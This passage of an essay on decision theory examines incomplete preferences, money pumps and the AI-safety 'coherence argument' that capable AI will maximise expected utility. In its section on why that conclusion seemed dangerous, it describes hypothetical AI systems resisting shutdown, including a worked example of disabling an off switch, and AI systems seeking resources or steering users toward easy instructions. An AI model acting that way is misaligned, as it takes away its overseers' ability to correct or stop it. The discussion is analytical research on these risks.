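- Rain has a probability of 0.3, and the middling outcome has a utility of 0.4.

If one option has higher expected utility than another on both pairs, it also has higher expected utility on their average. We can therefore add the average to the agent's set without changing any of its preferences. But the average doesn't correspond to any single probability distribution and utility function. The middling outcome in rain contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to expected utility on the first pair and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on the other, which average to 0.065. Dividing by the average probability of rain, 0.2, gives the outcome a utility of 0.325 when it rains. The same calculation for sun gives about 0.23. So the average assigns the same outcome different utilities depending on the weather, although neither original pair does.

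When preferences are complete, decision theorists exclude such cases with an axiom called state-independence. Roughly, if an agent prefers one lottery to another given that it rains, it must also prefer it given that the sun shines. Nau shows that this axiom is too weak without completeness, because the agent may have too few preferences to carry over from one state to another. In another of his examples, the usual axioms guarantee only that a certain lottery has an expected utility of at least 0.5, even though its expected utility is at least 0.564 under every pair of a probability distribution and a utility function that fits the agent's preferences.

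Nau proposes a stronger axiom that removes the discrepancy and lets us represent the preferences by a set of pairs. Others have used different axioms, and Zaffalon and Miranda thought the overall picture was still not entirely clear. This disagreement over how to separate an agent's beliefs from its values doesn't cast doubt on whether the agent's preferences can be both incomplete and orderly.

### Inertia and its costs

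None of these models determines what an agent does when it has a preferential gap. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which one option is the status quo and the agent gives it up only for an alternative it prefers. Much of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), makes this assumption precise and defends its rationality. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a choice between an established medical treatment and a new one. A doctor who follows Bewley's rule changes the treatment only if the new one is better on every probability the doctor takes seriously.

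*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, describes inertia as a form of caution, since you have little reason to change your position if you don't know whether the change will make you better off. Inertia also prevents some inconsistent sequences of choices. An agent that already has the better-paid legal career won't swap it for the musical career, so it can't then swap the musical career for the original legal one.

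One drawback is that the agent's choices depend on where it starts. An agent that is already a musician turns down both legal careers, while an agent with the same preferences that is already a lawyer turns down the musical career. Their choices differ only because they started in different careers, not because they value different things. It is also unclear what the status quo is for a graduate who has no career yet.

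Inertia can also make an agent miss a certain gain. Suppose someone offers it the bet on rain with 0.1 added, and then the opposite bet, also with 0.1 added. Each bet is worth between −0.1 and 0.3, so an agent that considers them one at a time refuses both. Together they pay 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 whether or not it rains. The agent would accept the two bets as a package, so it gets the gain if it knows that both offers are coming and plans for them together. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* describes a similar effect with lotteries, where an agent may prefer neither of two gambles to the status quo but prefer a mixture of them.

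Finally, inertia is of limited help when the agent prefers several alternatives to the status quo. If an unemployed person's position scores (1, 1), they prefer both the legal and the musical career to it. They then have no reason to stay where they are under the inertia rule, but they still have no preference between the two careers. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* mentions a few rules that the agent could add, such as picking some midpoint, but Bewley's theory doesn't include one.

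### Two rules for choosing from a menu

An agent can also choose without treating any option as the status quo. The most permissive rule allows it to choose any option unless it prefers another available one. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule, which allows an option only if it is best on at least one admissible weighting of the agent's utility functions. If the options are A, A+ and B, both rules allow A+ and B but exclude A. Levi's rule allows both because A+ is best if u₁ has more than about 47% of the weight, and B is best if u₁ has less.

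The rules differ when the options on a menu score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The agent doesn't prefer any of these options to another, so the permissive rule allows all three. But if u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, the options' weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two is always 5 or more, so (4, 4) is never best and Levi's rule excludes it.

One argument for Levi's rule uses a coin toss. A fair toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has expected scores of (5, 5), so the agent prefers the toss to (4, 4). If the toss is available, even the permissive rule excludes (4, 4). Evren proves a more general result for the preferences in his theory. When the menu includes every lottery over the options, the agent prefers nothing on the menu to a given option if and only if that option is best according to some function in the set. In effect, Levi's rule treats every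 menu as though the agent could also choose lotteries over its options.

That assumption isn't always reasonable. A city council might have to choose between a plan that is excellent for growth but terrible for the environment, a plan with the opposite effects, and a compromise. It might also have no acceptable way of deciding by lot. A coin toss would leave it with one of the two extreme plans, neither of which it prefers to the compromise. Levi's rule would allow a compromise that scored (6, 6), because that plan would be best when the two functions had equal weight. But the rule forbids the (4, 4) plan, and if the council can't randomise, it is hard to say which available plan the council should have preferred.

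Levi's rule also requires us to decide which weightings are admissible. If all the weight can go to u₁, then (10, 0) ties for best with (10, 1), although the agent prefers (10, 1). Requiring every function to have some weight avoids this, but on some menus it excludes options that the agent has no reason to reject. Suppose the menu consists of every pair of scores inside or on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). No option on it is preferred to (1, 0), but (1, 0) is best only if u₁ has all the weight.

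Under Levi's rule, each choice is one that some expected-utility maximiser with admissible weights would make, but a series of choices need not be. For example, an agent offered A+ or B may choose B, which is best if u₁ has less than about 47% of the weight. If it is then offered B or A, it may choose A, which is best if u₁ has more than half. No single weighting supports both choices, and the agent ends up with A when it could have kept A+.

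## The coherence argument for expected-utility-maximising AI

An agent that swaps its way from the better-paid legal career to the original one, by way of the musical career, has followed a dominated strategy: it could have kept something better in one respect it cares about and worse in none. Many writers on AI safety have argued that capable AI systems won't behave like this, and that they will therefore be expected-utility maximisers. Their coherence argument runs:

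1. If an agent is not an expected-utility maximiser, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers.

If this is right, preferential gaps are a defect that AI systems will lose as they become more capable.

### From vulnerabilities to utility functions

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro seems to have started this line of thought in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). He argued that a system able to improve itself will find and remove its vulnerabilities, the ways it loses resources and gets nothing in return, and will end up as the kind of rational agent von Neumann described, whatever its initial design. Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead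 of from axioms. In one of his examples, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so if she values apples at all, she would have done better not to trade. Her trades don't fit any single exchange rate, because she gave four apples for each orange and then accepted only two or three apples for an orange. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if an agent never needlessly gives up things it wants, we can describe it as trading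 everything at consistent rates, and those rates are its utilities.

He gives a similar argument for independence, using a version of Allais's example. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person faces a coin toss. If they lose, they get nothing. If they win, they get either the sure million or the 90% chance of $5 million, depending on the position of a switch. The switch starts at the sure million. Before the toss, the person has a 50% chance of $1 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch and get a 45% chance of $5 million. If they win the toss, they now prefer the sure million and pay another penny to move the switch back. *On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 post, denies that dropping independence makes an agent exploitable. In this example, someone who foresaw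 the second payment could refuse to make the first.

Yudkowsky admits that his examples are only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He puts more weight on the many separate results that all lead to expected utility, and he thinks no rival theory has as many. He doesn't expect any AI to be perfectly coherent, since that usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, we won't be able to spot its remaining mistakes, so it will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser.

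### Why the conclusion seemed dangerous

Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) list two theorems: that rational systems will resist shutdown and that they will seek more resources.

Suppose an expected-utility maximiser assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to not finishing it, and is sure to finish unless its operators switch it off. If there is a 20% chance that they will, its expected utility is 8. Disabling the switch would raise this to 10, so the system will disable it if doing so uses up less than 2 units of utility. The same reasoning applies to any task, and more money or computing power can help with almost any task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites formal results that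 expected-utility maximisers seek power for a wide range of utility functions, and that they avoid shutdown if they know about the switch. The paper adds that many alignment researchers worked only on making utility maximisers safe, because they thought advanced AI could not be anything else.

A developer might try to avoid these problems by giving an AI assistant a separate goal for each instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why this doesn't work if the assistant adds up its rewards across instructions. If an easy instruction earns it 10 and a hard one earns it 4, it has an incentive to persuade the user to give easy instructions. The assistant has complete preferences, since its total reward ranks every possible history against every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should instead rank two histories only when they contain the same instructions at the same times, and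 have a preferential gap between any two that don't. If the coherence argument is sound, a capable system would not keep those gaps.

Maximising expected utility isn't enough to make an AI dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it at everyone else's expense. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. A utility function can include such concerns. But arguments that AI systems will seek power often assume, as Thorstad notes, that the systems optimise for goals in something like the sense of expected-utility theory, and the coherence argument was meant to justify that assumption.

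### What the theorems assume

Writers who give the coherence argument often say that "coherence theorems" prove its first premise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them proves it.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Complete preferences over lotteries, and three other axioms | The agent maximises expected utility |
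| Savage | Complete preferences over acts, and further axioms, but no given probabilities | The agent maximises expected utility for some probabilities |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Complete preferences over propositions, and further axioms | The agent maximises expected utility for some probabilities |
| Dutch book | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | Some set of bets guarantees it a loss if those beliefs violate the laws of probability |
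| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | Those degrees of belief behave like probabilities |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over outcomes | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities |

The first three theorems assume completeness and don't mention dominated strategies. They imply that an agent with a preferential gap is not an expected-utility maximiser, but they don't imply that it will lose anything as a result. Savage's axioms may even conflict with avoiding dominated options. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* presents a proof that, if there are countably infinitely many possible states of the world, no agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and also always prefer a strictly dominating act to the act it dominates.

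Dutch book theorems involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They will give up an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, but they get only 0.8 apples however the coin lands. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid this mistake, as Bewley's agent does, because each of its probability distributions obeys the laws of probability. Some Dutch book arguments also assume that an agent will buy and sell a bet at the same price, which Bewley's agent won't do.

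That leaves the complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, which Yudkowsky calls "the real argument". Suppose someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| Policy | Score if it rains | Score if it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a good umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Carry a broken umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Carry nothing | 0 | 10 |

The good umbrella dominates the broken one, and no probability of rain makes the broken one the best choice. The other two policies are undominated. Taking the good umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 40%, and taking no umbrella is best if it is below 40%. More generally, by the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

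The theorem derives the probabilities but takes the scores as given. Its proof represents each policy as a list of scores, one for each state. It then separates the lists that the agent can achieve from the lists that would dominate its chosen policy, and the slope of the boundary between them gives the probabilities. If the agent has preferential gaps between outcomes, a single score for each outcome can't represent its preferences, so the first step of the proof fails.

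If we gave each outcome several scores, as in the career example, and found weights for all of them, we would show at most that some expected-utility maximiser could have chosen the same policy. As with Aumann's theorem, the agent could still have gaps in its preferences.

### Can a money pump supply completeness?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a short theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no sequence of moves can return the agent to its starting world after it has paid a positive total, its preferences contain no cycles. For example, if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, someone would have to pay it to move from world 3 back to world 1, because otherwise the three moves would form a money pump.

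Shah acknowledged that his theorem assumes completeness, because the function gives an amount for every pair of worlds. But he thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, since any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions. Thornley agreed that Shah had proved something about money pumps, but not that he had proved an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid them. Leaving out completeness matters here because it is the assumption in dispute.

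Yudkowsky tried to justify the missing axiom, completeness. If an agent has no preference between two goods, he said, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. On his argument, an agent that avoids money pumps must therefore have complete preferences. The complete class theorem would then apply, and the two steps together would amount to a coherence theorem.

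Thornley replied first that Yudkowsky had confused transitivity with the absence of cycles. Paying to trade in a circle shows that strict preferences shouldn't form a cycle, but the representation theorems need "at least as preferred as" to be transitive, which is a stronger condition. His second reply was that an agent with a gap in its preferences can accept a swap but doesn't have to. It can avoid the loss by adopting a policy of never choosing an option that it prefers less than one it has already turned down.

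Yudkowsky objected that a rock also escapes the complete class theorem, because it has no preferences. He wanted an example of an agent that powerfully steers the future without maximising expected utility or following dominated strategies. Thornley replied that we can imagine an agent as powerful as we like that prefers A to a slightly worse A− and has preferential gaps between B and each of them. Another participant suggested an agent that follows Thornley's policy and ranks one basket of fruit at least as high as another only if the first contains at least as many apples and at least as many bananas. The participant asked what advantage an expected-utility maximiser would have over this agent.

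Thornley seems right that the theorems don't prove the first premise. His hypothetical agent doesn't fully meet Yudkowsky's challenge, though, because describing such an agent doesn't show that anyone could build it or that it would do well in competition. Thornley accepted that if we build the most powerful agent we can without understanding it well, we may well get something close to an expected-utility maximiser, but he rejects the claim that money pumps would push a powerful agent with incomplete preferences towards completing them.

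### Rational requirements and predictions about AI

In this debate it is easy to run together three claims:

- Rationality requires complete preferences.
- Capable AI systems will have complete preferences.
- We can describe any behaviour as maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend the claim that rationality requires complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject it, as many decision theorists do. Neither position settles whether AI systems will have complete preferences. Developers might build useful systems without them even if rationality requires them, and training might produce them even if it doesn't.

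Some researchers include completeness in their definition of coherence. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values of language models, calls preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive. By this definition, an agent with a preferential gap is incoherent, but it won't necessarily follow dominated strategies.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) defines preferences as dispositions to choose, and suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to predict behaviour. But he finds no such argument for continuity. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however small. This may be unwise, but each penny buys some protection, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

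Bales's main objection is that avoiding exploitation has drawbacks as well as benefits. On a company board, for example, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, even if each director's preferences are transitive. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards vote this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

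Cycles or gaps in an AI system's preferences matter only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. A system that satisfies all the axioms can still lose money to people who lie to it or understand the stock market better. Teaching a system about finance might improve its performance more than making it satisfy the axioms. Satisfying them exactly can also require an impractical amount of computation. And a system with cyclic preferences may not want a successor without cycles. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C would pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers worse.

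Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects some pressure towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real risk. The balance could change if other AI systems become good at finding exploitable preferences, and Bales notes that access to a system's source code might make these easier to find.

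Others have defended this weaker version of the argument. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence as a pressure on AI systems, not a guarantee about them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, argues that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle, so competition may favour agents that behave as if they were maximising an objective. Levine adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward, although a trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal. Levine's argument gives a reason to expect fewer cycles, but an agent with preferential gaps need not have any, and Levine doesn't argue separately for completeness.

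### A utility function for any behaviour

Bales also describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem cyclic, but it may instead value a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. In that case, it gets what it wants every time, and some utility function represents its preferences.

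We can describe any behaviour as maximising a utility function by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else it could have done. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits this point to Shah. Such a function exists both for a system that resists being switched off and for one that allows it. So if we know only that some utility function fits an AI's behaviour, we can't predict whether it will resist shutdown or seek resources. An agent that treats its preferential gaps as permission to choose either option also maximises such a function, so the function's existence doesn't show that the agent's preferences are complete.

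*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It proposes numerical penalties for incoherent beliefs and choices, which fall to zero whenever some objective could explain a model's behaviour. But coherence doesn't restrict what that objective is, so the paper recommends using the penalties alongside other training signals. Beliefs create a further difficulty because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of beliefs and goals.

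To make predictions, we have to limit what an agent's utility function can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers only values over the state of the world at some final time. If Alice cares only about the fruit she has at the end, we can no longer explain her trades by saying she enjoyed making them. Bales suggests looking at how developers train AI systems, or arguing that AI systems are likely to have fairly simple utility functions. For example, if a system gains one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, at any time and place, it has an obvious use for more computers.

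These restrictions make completeness a substantive assumption again. If we consider only the careers an agent ends up with, and not the choices that led to them, no utility function represents an agent with a preferential gap between the musical career and each of the legal ones. The coherence argument would then have to show that a capable agent can't keep those gaps without following dominated strategies. Finding a more complicated utility function that fits the agent's behaviour wouldn't show this.

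## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

Suppose someone owns the Fabergé egg and has a preferential gap between it and the wedding album. A dealer offers them the album in exchange for the egg. If they accept, the dealer will offer the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. The owner knows about both offers from the start. If they accept both, they will have paid a dollar for an egg they could have kept for nothing.

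Ruth Chang described a case of this form in 1997. Gustafsson calls it the single-souring money pump and begins his defence of completeness with it. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with a dollar less. The owner prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. They don't prefer A to B, or B to A−, so they can swap A for B and then B for A− without either swap going against a preference. But they end up with A−, which is worse than the A they started with.

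The outcome depends on how the owner chooses when their preferences don't settle the matter. If they toss a coin at each offer, they keep the egg half the time, end up with the album a quarter of the time, and end up with A− a quarter of the time. The losses grow if the dealer keeps offering the album whenever the owner has the egg, and the egg in return for the album plus a dollar whenever they have the album. Over a hundred offers, the owner makes about fifty swaps. About half of these return the egg, so the owner loses about $25, provided that the gap remains after they lose that much money.

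It matters that the owner knows what is coming, because someone who loses money to a better-informed dealer may have reasonable preferences and only lack information.

### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. Agents with cyclic preferences are vulnerable to forcing money pumps. Gustafsson imagines someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when they can't taste the difference. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. They have a cup with one lump and will get up to three offers: to pay a penny and keep the cup, to swap it for a cup with two lumps, and to swap it for a cup with three. Accepting any offer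 ends the series.

The coffee drinker can use backward induction, which means predicting their choice at the last offer and using it to decide about the one before. They would accept the last offer, because they prefer three lumps to one. Refusing the middle offer therefore amounts to choosing three lumps, so they would accept it and get two lumps, which they prefer. Refusing the penny offer then amounts to choosing two lumps. They prefer one lump to two, even at the cost of a penny, so they pay. They could have kept the cup for nothing by refusing all three offers, but given their preferences, they would have accepted the middle offer if they had refused the first.

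The single-souring pump is non-forcing, meaning that the owner can accept both offers without going against a preference, but can also refuse either one. Gustafsson doubts that rationality positively *permits* either option when there is a gap, but he needs only the claim that neither is irrational. The pump is therefore an unreliable way to take someone's money, since the dealer may only end up swapping an album for an egg. But Gustafsson thinks that an owner who accepts both offers is irrational, and he tries to work out which swap is the mistake.

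### Why Gustafsson blames the first swap

Gustafsson's argument uses four principles:

- Unexploitability: if an agent knows what offers it will face, and could keep X by refusing them all, it does not follow a plan that leaves it with a souring of X that it prefers less than X.
- Rational decomposition: if a sequence of choices violates a requirement of rationality, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
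- Decision-tree separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Accepting both offers violates unexploitability. By decomposition, if the owner's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the swaps was irrational. It can't be the swap of the album for A−, because by then the owner could no longer keep the egg without paying, and they preferred neither of the two remaining options to the other. So the mistake was to give up the egg. This is also the swap the owner would regret, because they turned down something they prefer to what they ended up with. By future-choice independence, if it is irrational to give up the egg and later buy it back,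 it is just as irrational to give up the egg and keep the album.

Gustafsson generalises this to a rule of precaution, which says that an agent should not give up X for a later choice between Y and a souring of X unless it prefers Y to the souring. An owner who follows this rule keeps the egg and avoids the single-souring pump.

Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested a counterexample to decomposition. An agent is undecided between two rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. The first supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−, but both put A above A−. So perhaps neither swap is irrational, although the sequence is. Gustafsson replies that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. If no choice is irrational when the agent makes it, the irrationality of the sequence never guides the agent away from completing it.

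Suppose the owner always settles such cases in the album's favour, and so is certain that they would keep the album. The precaution rule still forbids them to give up the egg, which is odd because giving it up seems harmless. Gustafsson answers that his argument doesn't depend on what the owner believes. He adds that the argument would fail if it were irrational for the owner to depart from their usual choice, but that such a requirement would violate separability.

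### A pump that makes the agent pay

Precaution protects the owner from the single-souring pump but exposes them to another. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap persists when one option is made slightly worse, it also persists when the other is. B− is the album with a dollar less, and A−− is the egg with two dollars less. The owner has a gap between any version of the egg and any version of the album.

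In a scheme from the economist Peter Hammond, the owner first decides whether to face a later choice between A− and B or one between A and B−. Either way, they may end up with a worse version of something they could have had, and taking precautions doesn't help. But the dealer may again end up just swapping one object for the other.

Gustafsson's precaution money pump removes this uncertainty. The owner starts with the egg and gets up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series, and refusing all four leaves the owner with the egg at no cost.

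| Offer | If the owner accepts | What Gustafsson's principles imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− (the egg, a dollar less) | Accept, because refusing might lead to A−− and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to A− |
| 2 | A−− (the egg, two dollars less) | Accept or refuse, because refusing leads to B |
| 3 | B (the album) | Accept, because refusing might lead to B− and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to B |
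| 4 | B− (the album, a dollar less) | Accept or refuse, because refusing leaves A |

The reasoning starts from the bottom row. The owner has a gap between B− and A, so they might choose either. Precaution therefore requires them to take the album at the third offer. At the second offer, they then effectively face a choice between A−− and B, and again might choose either. So precaution requires them to accept the first offer and pay a dollar for an egg they already own. If the gap is wide enough, the dealer can combine many copies of the scheme and ask for a large sum at the start.

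A well-known difficulty for backward induction is that an agent who could reach a later offer only by choosing irrationally may have no reason to expect to be rational when it gets there. Gustafsson's argument avoids this difficulty because the owner needs to trust their own rationality only at points they could reach without having already been irrational. He supposes that the owner could reach the fourth offer without any irrational choice, and shows that refusing the third would then be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning rules out reaching the third offer rationally, and then the second.

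Finally, Gustafsson generalizes from this one scheme. He holds that if certain preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. It therefore doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a dealer. He concludes that rationality requires complete preferences.

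### Thornley's policy

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an owner who trades the egg for the album will refuse to buy the egg back for a dollar, because having the egg and a dollar less is worse than keeping the egg, which they turned down.

The policy also defeats the precaution pump. An owner who refuses A− at the first offer must also refuse A−− at the second. If they refuse the album at the third, they must refuse the soured album at the fourth. They know in advance that they will end up with the egg or the album at no cost, so they have no reason to pay at the start.

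Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences by choosing one option when it prefers another that the policy forbids. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y. If the agent prefers Y to Z, then by transitivity it also prefers X to Z, so the policy rules out Z as well.

The policy might still rule out everything the agent can get. But an agent that foresees its own choices won't turn down X to reach a point where every option is worse than X. The argument therefore assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers it will face, and that it can use backward induction. An agent that doesn't meet the last two conditions might lose money whatever its preferences were.

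Chance makes the policy harder to apply. Suppose the owner gives up the egg for a coin toss. If it lands heads, they get the egg and the album, and if it lands tails, they can choose between A− and A−−. This may be a reasonable gamble, but after tails the policy rules out both options because each is worse than the egg they turned down, even though they should obviously take A−. The policy needs to apply to whole plans, including what to do after each outcome of the toss, not just to the objects the owner ends up with.

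### Petersen's choice rule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) responds to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with preferential gaps follow dominated strategies. In it, Petersen developed a rule for plans, intended to make agents resist both forcing and non-forcing money pumps and never pass up a certain gain.

The rule builds on one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Bradley's rule first eliminates any option if the agent prefers another to it, then any option that the agent ranks equally with an eliminated one. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a preferential gap between X and Z. The usual permissive rule allows X and Z, while Bradley's allows only X. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the two rules agree. Bradley proved that his rule always leaves at least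 one option if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids cycles that contain a strict preference.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, requires that a plan pass Bradley's test among the plans still available and that the agent had no better plan available earlier. The second condition only breaks ties between plans that pass the test, so it never makes the agent act against a preference. In the single-souring pump, the album and A− both pass the test at the second offer, but the owner could earlier have kept the egg, which is better than A−, so the rule excludes A−.

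The rule also leads the owner to take A− after tails in the coin toss, because a plan to gamble and take A− was always better than a plan to gamble and take A−−. And it keeps the owner from passing up a guaranteed gain. Suppose the owner could swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. An owner who followed Bewley's inertia rule one offer at a time would refuse the album and miss the dollar. Petersen's rule allows them to end up with the album or with the egg plus a dollar, but not with the egg alone.

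Petersen proved that the rule works for several kinds of agent. One kind compares all the available plans and picks one without asking whether it will later depart from that plan. For these agents, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for agents that use backward induction doesn't need this restriction, but these agents need a way to handle points where they might choose either of two options. Petersen borrows a procedure from Rabinowicz that considers each possibility separately. If the egg's owner would keep the album, they can end up with the egg or the album. If they would buy the egg back, they should keep it in the first place. Comparing these results leaves both the egg and the album as possible outcomes.

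These proofs assume that the agent's preferences are stable, and Petersen works with precise probabilities, so they don't cover every agent with incomplete preferences. In particular, they don't directly cover Bewley's agent, which has a set of probability distributions.

An agent that follows the rule can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. From a menu of A, A+ and B, it may choose either A+ or B, as if it were indifferent between them. But from a menu of A+, B and a sweetened version of B, it may still choose A+. No single complete ranking fits the choices it may make from both menus.

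### Is the rejected egg a sunk cost?

Resolute choice means sticking to a plan in order to avoid losses, and Gustafsson discusses six versions. The strongest requires an agent to follow its plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences already take account of everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. In another version, adopting a plan removes the agent's ability to depart from it. He replies that this adds an option missing from the original problem, and that the dealer could make this option costly. In a third version, the agent's preferences change to fit the plan, which he takes as a concession that the original preferences were defective.

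Two further versions appeal to a desire, one to stick to the plan and the other not to be exploited. An owner who minds being exploited might prefer the album to "A−, when I could have kept the egg". Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake, since the egg is no longer available for free.

The remaining version, the conservative approach, requires an agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule are close to this. Gustafsson admits that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires the conservative approach, but he doesn't think it does. Suppose that, in the precaution pump, the owner planned to keep the egg and has reached the fourth offer. Their only reason not to plan on B− was that they could have had B instead, and this reason no longer applies because they have turned down B. Gustafsson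 also agrees with John Broome that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything.

This is a good argument that an owner who departs from the plan makes no new mistake, but it gives little reason to think they will depart from it. The usual warning about sunk costs is for people who let the past override what they now prefer, such as someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. The egg's owner has no preference to override at the fourth offer. They could choose by flipping a coin, and nobody would object that the coin is irrelevant. Choosing based on what they have turned down is no less rational, and it prevents a loss that the coin flip would sometimes cause.

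Separability doesn't count against this, because it implies only that neither option is irrational at the fourth offer. The owner can take the permissible option that fits the policy every time. Refusing to pay at the start breaks the precaution rule, but the owner still ends up with the egg or the album, and so never violates unexploitability. An agent that can reliably avoid paying for what it could keep seems to have little reason to pay a dollar as a precaution against its own future choices.

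Broome and the economist Michael Mandler had given earlier answers. Gustafsson cites Broome for the principle that accepting both swaps is irrational. But to derive the precaution rule, Gustafsson has to treat the first swap as the mistake, and on Broome's vagueness view there may be no answer to which swap was the mistake.

Mandler's answer relies on the distinction between psychological preferences and preferences revealed by choice, for which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) cites his work. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) also credits him with the point that someone with transitive but incomplete psychological preferences may choose in cycles when they have to choose. An owner who accepts both swaps is an example. If the owner's preferences are those revealed by their choices, they are complete but cyclic, and the pump is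 an argument against cycles. If their preferences are psychological, they contain no cycle, and the owner can avoid the loss by changing how they choose. The pump does not show, on either reading, that the owner needs to complete their preferences.

### Unforeseen offers and lost memories

Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, expecting no more offers. The dealer then returns and offers the egg for a dollar. Thornley's policy still works because the owner remembers turning down the egg and keeps the album. An extended version of Petersen's rule gives the same result.

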